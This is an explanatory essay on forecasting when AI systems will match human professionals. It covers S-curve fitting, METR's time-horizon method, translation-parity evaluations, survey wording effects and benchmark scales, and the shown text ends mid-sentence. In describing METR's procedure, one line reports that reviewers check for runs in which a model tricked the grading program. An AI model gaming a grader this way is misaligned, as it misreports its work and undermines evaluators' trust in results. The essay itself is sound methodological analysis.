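# Forecasting when machines will match human professionals at a skill, and why an S-curve is weak evidence

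## S-curves and the claims that rest on them

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Biologists use it to describe populations that fill a habitat, epidemiologists the running total of cases in an outbreak, and economists the spread of a new product. It is also used in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). People plot the progress of machines at a skill such as coding or reading medical scans, extend the curve, and read off the year in which it crosses the level of human professionals. Others expect the same curve to level off first and conclude that machines will never reach that level. Both forecasts depend on a part of the curve that nobody has observed yet.

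### The logistic curve

The most used S-curve is the logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as a differential equation, a rule that gives the speed of growth at any moment from the level at that moment:

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

The level is y (users, kilometres per hour, whatever the vertical axis shows), and y' is the speed at which it grows. Three quantities fix the curve:

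- The growth rate, k, is how fast y grows relative to its own size while it is still small.
- The ceiling, L, is the level at which the curve flattens.
- The inflection point, t₀, is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. On a logistic curve it comes when y reaches half of L.

The logistic differential equation determines the curve's shape but not the time of its inflection point, t₀. That time appears in the solution, y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), and changing it shifts the whole curve earlier or later.

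In the equation, the factor y increases growth, as when every infected person can infect others. The damping factor, (1 − y/L), is the share of the ceiling still unfilled, and it slows growth as the level rises. While y is tiny compared with L, the damping factor is almost exactly 1, which leaves y' ≈ ky. This is the equation of exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling at equal intervals. A logistic curve is therefore, for practical purposes, exponential at first.

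Some numbers make this concrete. Take a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate of 0.5 a year:

| Level | Growth per year | Growth as a share of the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 25% |
| 90 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 99 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

An exponential that starts from 1 with the same growth rate reaches 11 when the logistic curve reaches 10, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. By the time the logistic curve reaches 50, the exponential has reached 99.

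Growth at 90 matches growth at 10 in the table because the logistic curve is symmetrical, but not all S-curves are. Sandberg and colleagues point out that many other forms of damping also produce an S, some with a long, gentle approach to the ceiling and some with an abrupt stop. These curves can coincide for the whole of the early rise, which is one reason early data are weak evidence of where growth will end.

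### Adoption, performance and test scores

Writers on technology draw S-curves of at least three different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

One kind of S-curve tracks adoption, the share of people or firms that use a technology. The classical account sorts users into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards, with the inflection point between the early and late majorities. Adoption cannot exceed 100%, though it may level off lower. It is a poor measure of quality. A machine could read scans better than radiologists for years before most hospitals bought one, and a mediocre product can spread fast if it is cheap.

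A curve that tracks performance, such as how fast an aircraft flies or how long a task a program can complete, has no natural maximum of 100%. The ceiling may come from physics, cost, or the point at which nobody wants to pay for more, and a forecaster has to work out which.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems, usually by the percentage of tasks solved. The score cannot exceed 100%, so it has to flatten even if the systems keep improving. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay on charts of this type, objects that an exponential fitted to percentages eventually exceeds 100%. One chart it discusses, of scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, has a dashed exponential that abruptly turns flat at the top. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer from a flat score that the ability behind it has stopped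 growing. A score that levels off near 100% is saturated, meaning that it can hardly rise further, and this shows only that the test has run out of hard questions.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, devised a measure with no fixed upper limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the system is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) put the time horizon of the best models at the time at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities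 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

These figures come mostly from software tasks and do not apply to everything else a professional does. When METR (2026) compared domains, time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

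### A long rise made of several technologies

The record for the fastest aircraft is a performance curve whose whole history is known. Piston engines and propellers raised the record from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in April 1939, when Fritz Wendel flew a Messerschmitt Me 209. After that, the technology had little room to improve. In 2017, 78 years later, the fastest piston-engined aircraft in level flight reached 855 km/h.

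The record kept climbing because jets took over. A Gloster Meteor flew at 976 km/h in November 1945, and a Lockheed P-80R reached 1,004 km/h in June 1947. By then the gains from jets were shrinking too. Time's *Science at the Barrier*, a report on the P-80R flight, put the gain over the previous year's British record at only 7.8 miles per hour (13 km/h). The last 70 miles per hour took half of the engine's power, and Lockheed's designer, Clarence Johnson, called the drag curve beyond that point "almost vertical". An observer in 1947 had the flattening data and a good physical reason to expect a ceiling close to the speed of sound.

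It was the limit for that kind of aeroplane, and new designs got past it, slowly at first. In March 1956 the British Fairey Delta 2 flew at 1,822 km/h, about 500 km/h above the 1955 record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts average growth at 16 miles per hour a year up to the 1955 record and 129 miles per hour a year from then until 1965. The 1956 jump equalled 19 years of progress at the earlier rate.

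Then the curve went flat again. The Lockheed SR-71 set a record of 3,530 km/h in July 1976 that still stands. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander counts three or four generations of technology in this history. He attributes the final plateau partly to engines reaching their limit and partly to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything better. The second cause probably deserves more weight, because in 2004 NASA's X-43A, an uncrewed air-breathing aircraft, flew at 10,870 km/h after being released from another aircraft. That flight doesn't count toward the record, which covers only crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. The plateau at 3,530 km/h therefore reflects funding decisions and the record's rules as well as the limits of engines.

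Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose a similar model for AI, except that the components multiply, whereas in aviation a new engine replaced the old one. A system's ability is the product of its base model, which developers train on large amounts of text, and its skill at step-by-step reasoning, which they train afterwards. Each component follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with spaced-out inflection points grows exponentially at first, then grows at a falling rate as one component after another flattens, and levels off once the last has passed its inflection point. In this model, AI ability can keep rising smoothly for as long as researchers keep adding components, but the curve of total ability does not show whether they will find the next one.

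### Two arguments from one picture

Suppose a chart shows machines climbing steeply towards the level of human professionals, and someone argues that human level is near because the skill is on the steep part of its curve. Such claims usually rest on a short calculation. For example, Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Going from 110-minute tasks to 167-hour tasks takes six and a half doublings, which at seven months each is a little under four years. If each doubling took half as long, the total would be a little under two years.

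The arithmetic is sound, and changing the doubling time shifts the result by years. But the result holds only if the doublings continue all the way to the target, which requires a ceiling well above it. A steep slope does not establish that the ceiling is that high. The speed record for piston-engined aircraft was rising steeply in the 1930s, but no amount of further effort would have taken propeller aircraft to 1,800 km/h.

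Skeptics reply that every exponential becomes an S-curve, so progress will level off before machines match human professionals. Ge and colleagues make a careful version of this argument. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper. They concluded that a plateau soon was plausible, but so was continued exponential growth, and that data alone could not rule out either. Later models had time horizons far above the fitted curve, making this one of many cases in which forecasters announced a slowdown too early.

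It is still true that no process grows forever, and Alexander accepts this even though he finds the slogan annoying. But growth that must stop somewhere could stop below the human level, at it, or far beyond it, so an argument that AI will stop short has to give a reason why growth would end below the human level. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* does estimate where the limits will take effect, which is once AI reaches human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". A magnitude is a factor of ten, so the estimate covers machines with anywhere from a tenth of human knowledge to ten times as much, a range too wide to show whether AI will stop short of the human level.

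### What a forecaster needs to know

To choose between the two arguments, a forecaster needs to know where the ceiling is, whether human performance lies below it, and how fast the gap between machine and human is closing. The human level must be specified as carefully as the machine's. Parity means performing as well as a named human group under stated conditions, and "as good as radiologists" could refer to trainees or senior specialists, with or without the patient's history.

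How much the ceiling matters is easy to see on the logistic curve. Let a system stand at 10 today, with a growth rate of 0.5 a year, and compare the time to parity under a ceiling of 100 and a ceiling of 1,000:

| Human level | Years to parity, ceiling 100 | Years to parity, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 90 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| 110 | never | 5.0 |

If the human level is 30, the ceiling hardly matters, and a forecaster could rely on the growth rate alone. If the human level is 90, the lower ceiling doubles the wait, and if it is 110, the ceiling determines whether the machine ever reaches parity. Yet the two systems look much alike today, with one gaining 4.5 points a year and the other 4.95.

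The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and a ratio near 1 means the evidence is weak. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four growth curves, one of which levels off, fit the time-horizon data equally well but give different forecasts, so the data are weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Suppose a forecaster would expect the steep rise seen so far with a probability of 90% if the ceiling lies above human level, and 80% if it lies below. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, and a forecaster who began at even odds should move to a 53% probability that the ceiling lies above human level.

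## Stating the forecast so that it can be checked

"AI will soon translate contracts as well as professionals" sounds like a forecast, but nobody could ever show it to be false. If machines still make bad mistakes in ten years, its author can reply that "soon" meant fifteen, or that the professionals in question were mediocre ones. Asking whether human performance lies below the ceiling makes sense only once the forecaster has fixed both sides of the comparison. That takes six choices, and each of them can move the date:

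| What to settle | Brings the date forward | Pushes the date back |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Single sentences from standard leases | Whole contracts, including negotiated ones |
| Humans | The median translator, without AI | The best translator, or a team that uses AI |
| Time, tools and cost | A rushed translator, a machine on any budget | A normal deadline, a machine that must be cheaper |
| Reliability | Better on average | No serious error in 99 contracts out of 100 |
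| Judges | Bilingual amateurs | Legal translators who read the whole contract |
| Event | First successful demonstration | Routine use by law firms |

### What happened to one claim of parity

Translation researchers have already disputed most of these choices. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues reported that their system matched professionals at translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences in random order, and their scores for the machine and human translations did not differ significantly. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the same translations with a different test.

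Whether a machine appears to match professionals can depend on how much text is compared. When professional translators compared isolated sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human's 41.4%, a gap that could easily be chance. With whole articles, they preferred the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%. Some faults are visible only across sentences. For example, the machine called one event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. In a contract, that kind of error could turn one defined term into two.

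The result also depended on the language in which the texts were first written. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. The machine scored slightly higher than the human on that half, though the difference was not significant. The human was clearly ahead on sentences first written in Chinese.

A claim about a whole profession also has to say how much of the work it covers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave an even chance that within 25 years AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, but raising the share to 99% doubled the time to 50 years.

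Professionals also differ from one another, sometimes by more than they differ from the machine. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second human translation from another agency, which edited it heavily for fluency. When judges compared whole articles for accuracy, they preferred the first human version to the second by 64% to 27%, a wider margin than the first version's lead over the machine. The machine was not significantly worse than the second version on accuracy, though it still lost on fluency. Whether the machine had matched professionals on accuracy therefore depended on which agency's translation it was compared with.

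The forecast also needs to specify whether the humans may use AI. Many professional translators now correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. A machine matches a translator who uses that same machine only when the translator's corrections no longer improve the text, which happens much later than the machine beating a translator who works alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) keeps the human standard fixed in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by requiring the system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional as professionals performed in 2025. However, a footnote to the article gives the standard as "the top human performance", which is higher.

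That definition caps the cost of running the system at five times the cost of equivalent human labour. Other definitions require the machine to be cheaper than the human, so they would exclude a system that cost three times as much as a translator, while this one would allow it. The time given to the translators also matters, because they do better work when they have time to check it.

A reliability standard of no errors would fail the professionals too. One of the researchers, who did not know which translation was which, found at least one error in 81 of 150 sentences from the first human translation and in 118 of the machine's. For contracts, it makes more sense to count serious errors, such as a wrong payment date or a missing "not".

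Raising the required success rate delays the forecast date even when the task stays the same. Suppose a system succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks but reaches 80% only on two-hour tasks. If its time horizons double every seven months, it needs two doublings, or another 14 months, to handle eight-hour tasks at 80%.

### Who decides, and what counts as a win

Läubli and colleagues also found that two professional translators rated the human translation well above the machine's, while three language-technology researchers, all native Chinese speakers, saw no significant difference. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that the professionals also agreed with each other more often than the researchers did.

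Expert judges still need a scoring rule, because the weight given to each quality can change the result. *TransLaw* (2025), a test of machine translation on Hong Kong court judgments, had ten certified legal translators score accuracy, coherence and style, which were weighted 60%, 30% and 10%. The official human translations were relatively strong on coherence and style, which had the smaller weights. A machine that scored one point higher than the human translations on accuracy and one point lower on each of the other two would win by 0.2 points under those weights, but lose by a third of a point if all three counted equally.

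A badly worded question can measure the judges' opinions instead of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and everyone else "slow" thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote.

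Hassan and colleagues inferred parity from the lack of a significant difference between human and machine. A small or noisy test is less likely to detect such a difference, so under this rule a developer can claim parity more easily by collecting less evidence. A better claim would specify in advance how large the test must be and what result would count as parity.

It's fair to ask whether the critics simply changed the test until humans won. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), an early reply to Hassan and colleagues, openly assumed that professionals were still better and that the usual tests failed to show it. The new experiments used only a few judges. But in 2019 WMT, the field's annual competition, adopted original source texts and gave judges the surrounding document. Under those rules, human translators beat an English-to-Czech system that had outscored human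 translation a year earlier.

Machines matched professionals at news translation in 2018 under that year's rules, but a year later they had not done so under the stricter ones. Test designers kept making the tests harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025) describes a test with whole documents, professional annotators and source texts chosen for their difficulty. By November 2026, *REBEAL* (2026) had reported that human reference translations no longer ranked best in WMT campaigns with expert annotators. On legal texts, *TransLaw* reported in 2025 that the official human version was still better. A 2017 forecast that machines would soon translate as well as professionals could have been right within a year or wrong for much longer, depending on the test.

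### A loose version and a checkable one

The loose version is the sentence at the start of this section:

> AI will soon translate contracts as well as professionals.

A checkable version needs a date and an answer to each choice in the table:

> By 31 December 2028, a commercially available AI system working without human help will match legal translators at translating contracts from Chinese into English. The test will use 200 unpublished commercial contracts drafted in Chinese. For each contract, a translator picked at random from a register of certified legal translators will produce a version without AI, at the usual fee and deadline and with the usual reference works. The AI version must cost no more than the human one. Three other certified legal translators, who do not know which version is which, will read both in full, choose the better one and mark any error that changes a party's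 rights or duties. The forecast is correct if most judges prefer the AI version for at least 100 contracts and the AI makes such errors in no more contracts than the humans do. If nobody runs the test by that date, the forecast is void.

The forecaster then assigns the forecast a probability, say 70%. If the system were only as good as the human translators, judges would prefer its version for between 43% and 57% of 200 contracts in about 19 out of 20 such contests. A claim of clear superiority should therefore require more than 57%. A claim about routine use could instead be tested by counting how many law firms send out AI translations that no translator has checked.

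The checkable version of the forecast leaves out confidential negotiations, other languages and clients who phone with questions, so it could come true while law firms go on hiring translators. A forecaster can address this by writing several narrow claims that together cover what the reader cares about, since making the claim vague again would only hide what was left out.

### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

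*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that wording alone can move a forecast. It reports a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, so the dates respondents predicted are useful as evidence about wording but not as current forecasts.

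One group of 1,714 respondents forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047. In answer to another question, 774 respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2116. A table in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives 2110 for occupations using the same method, but this six-year difference is small compared with the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations.

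Both questions told respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job made up of those tasks, so the occupation date should not be much later, if it is later at all. Yet the gap has appeared in all three published surveys:

| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
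|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is unlikely to come from differences between the people asked, because AI Impacts assigned questions at random (Grace, 2025, *FAQ*). The years printed in some versions of the questions can't explain the gap either, because half of the respondents had to supply the years themselves, and Adamczewski gives their median answers for a 50% chance as 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

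Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list some candidates. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could make the task date earlier, but it would explain a 69-year gap only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely. The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date. A future survey could test this by leaving out the naming step for half of its respondents.

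Respondents may also think of a job as more than its tasks, or predict adoption instead of feasibility despite the instruction. Careful readers also confuse feasibility with adoption. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the occupation forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording explicitly excluded deployment.

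The form of the question also affected the date. When the question was about tasks, respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave the chance for fixed years implied 34 years. But changing the wording doesn't always have an effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the question covered "every or almost every task". The 50% date was 2060, nearly the same as the 2016 survey's date for every task. Definitions don't explain all disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

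Most readers see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven reported at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the task date. Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers, which with some other changes of method gives a median of 2073. Pooling discourages people from picking the date they like, but 2073 isn't the answer to any question the respondents were asked, and it hides how unstable their answers are.

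AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in April and May 2026, but it used the AGI definition described above, so we can't tell from its forecasts whether the old gap has closed. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, on the condition that it does, put it in 2050. A forecaster with exactly those views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

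## Choosing a measure of the skill

Judges would run the contract test described above only once, at the end of 2028, so anyone who wants to check the forecast's progress before then needs something to measure and plot every few months. Growth in a benchmark score, the obvious choice, can speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to the skill.

### Why scores bend

Suppose that a system has some level of ability, that a question has some difficulty, and that only the gap between the two matters. A common formula for the chance of a right answer is:

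chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year and each year's system takes three tests. All questions within a test are equally hard, with a difficulty of −4 on the easy test, 0 on the middle one and 4 on the hard one.

| Year | Ability | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
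|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | −1 | 95% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 98% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 99.3% | 73% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |

Ability grows at a constant rate, but scores on the middle test follow an S-curve, with gains of 15, 23, 23 and 15 points. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to those scores would find an inflection point in year 2 and a ceiling at 100%, but both come from the test. On the easy test, the same five systems seem to have plateaued. On the hard test, their scores multiply by about 2.6 a year, which looks like exponential growth. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which spreads the S-curve over more years but doesn't remove it.

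Faulty questions lower the highest score a system can reach. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect system will score only about 90%, and its progress will seem to have stalled. Guessing raises the lowest scores, to 25% when each question offers four options. A very hard test can also miss years of early progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two early OpenAI language models, GPT and GPT-2. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

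### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon gets round the bend by using the same formula in reverse: METR fixes the chance of success, usually at 50%, and solves for the difficulty. The calculation has six steps:

1. METR's staff assemble self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. The set they introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a human anywhere from a second to just under 30 hours.
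2. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock, typically about four people per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half. For 29% of the tasks there are no usable timings, and METR uses an expert's estimate.
3. Each AI model attempts each task several times. Reviewers check for runs in which it tricked the grading program.
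4. For each model, METR fits the curve 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t)), where t is the human time for a task. This is the formula from the start of the section, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
5. The fitted h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and β about 0.6, which makes the 80% time horizon roughly 70 minutes.
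6. METR plots the time horizons against the models' release dates, on an axis where every doubling takes up the same space. The slope of a straight line through the points gives the doubling time.

The method uses release dates only in the last step. The steady doubling is therefore a finding rather than something built into the method, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out.

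The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time a system can work by itself. Systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than humans do. A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

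### How uncertain the hours are

The scale has no upper limit, but the longest tasks in a test set limit how far up the scale it can measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a human more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few long tasks, and so few failures among them, the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50% is very uncertain. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In November it introduced tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

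When a model is near the limit of what the tasks can measure, small choices in the analysis have large effects on the result. In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few research-engineering tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks.

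In another check, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. This happens because one curve has to fit both the short tasks and the long ones. A few failures on trivial tasks had made the curve shallow, and removing them made it steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

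The choice of tasks matters at least as much. When METR (2026) expanded its set from about 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

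The trend is more reliable than the levels because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the slope. If every human time were 2.3 times too long, every time horizon would be too, and the whole line on the chart would move up. A forecast date would still shift, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over eight months if each doubling takes seven. That hardly matters for a forecast about the 2040s, but it could change the answer for one about next year. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. For example, if stronger contractors did the harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short and the real trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this and has asked METR for it.

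Very long time horizons may not be a meaningful measure of skill, even if tasks are timed accurately. Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that most software projects lasting many months are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. METR already applies this logic to simpler cases and counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If big projects split up as easily, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, and a longer time horizon would no longer indicate more skill. Cotra doubts that splitting projects up will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

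### Putting many tests on one scale

Timing humans is slow and expensive. Ho and colleagues avoid it by combining scores that already exist. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and assume that:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. A newer model scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. The newer model also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. A third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%. Its capability is 4, which puts it four units above the old model even though the two have no test in common.

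Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts the numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point and the size of the unit can't be determined from the scores. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed both by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

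GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the resulting scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. The scale agrees fairly well with METR's measure. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to convert capability into time horizons, and it gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's estimates.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A general scale could mislead someone forecasting a single profession if developers were concentrating on something else. Most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, where the curve is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. The method is also affected by every fault in the original benchmarks,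 and if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count twice.

A change in the kinds of tests people write can look like a change in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. At that time, developers were about to release models trained to reason step by step, and researchers were writing more tests of reasoning, so some of the acceleration may come from the change in tests. The method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

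### Better, but by how much?

Critics of AI measurement object that ability scores may rank systems correctly without showing how far apart they are, just as a four-star hotel is better than a two-star hotel but not necessarily twice as good. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

The objection applies even to the simple example at the start of this section, where ability rose by one unit a year only because the formula defines the unit that way. We could instead define strength as e raised to the power of ability, and convert difficulty the same way. The chance of success is then the system's strength divided by the sum of its strength and the converted difficulty. Strength grows exponentially (0.14, 0.37, 1, 2.7, 7.4), but every predicted score stays the same, so no test result could show which version is right.

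Two well-known charts of AI progress look very different but largely show the same finding in different units. Capability on the scale of Ho and colleagues has risen roughly in a straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially, and capability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon.

Time horizons are measured in hours, which are a real unit of human work but harder to accept as a unit of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the time horizon went from about 5 hours to about 12. If hours measured ability, that one step would be bigger than all previous progress in AI put together.

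Counting doublings of the time horizon is a more plausible measure than counting hours, but doublings are not equal steps either. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimated how hard each METR task is for AI from which models solved it. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

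The choice of unit can move a forecast by years. The first three scores on the middle test are 12%, 27% and 50%. A straight line from the first score to the third reaches 99% 2.6 years after the third score, while a straight line through the abilities behind the same scores takes 4.6 years.

Stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the systems. It doesn't change the date of parity either, provided that humans and machines take the same test, because both sets of scores are stretched in the same way and still cross at the same moment. But it does change the distance between scores, so a statement such as "machines are 90% of the way to human level" isn't meaningful unless the unit has a meaning of its own.

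Success rates on a fixed kind of task are meaningful whatever the right unit of ability turns out to be. For example, a law firm can use the knowledge that a system completes 60% of four-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each model's chance of completing tasks of 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and so on against its release date.

The trend in METR's chart also holds up reasonably well. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities from their own model, suitably rescaled, the points almost coincided with METR's. A forecaster can still extend a line because past progress has been linear on that scale. But this is an observed pattern that could end, and the same progress would be a curve on another scale.

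### A procedure for choosing

1. Take tasks from the work that the forecast is about, and have the professionals do the same tasks under the same conditions. It is tempting to use only tasks that a program can grade, but this leaves out work that calls for judgment. In November 2026 METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
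2. Make sure there is room above the human level. If professionals score 97% and faulty questions limit everyone to 98%, the test can barely show a machine overtaking them.
3. Read through a sample of the failures to see how many come from faulty tasks, and work out what score guessing would earn.
4. If the measure ranks tasks by time, price or anything else, check that systems really do fail more often on the higher-ranked ones. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos. METR also notes that on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from paid software jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it.
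5. Match the number of tasks to the reliability in the forecast. METR estimates that a 99% time horizon would need about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.
6. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable tasks, timings and curves, and convert the spread of results into years.

Even a well-chosen measure wears out as systems improve. It is no longer discriminating between them when:

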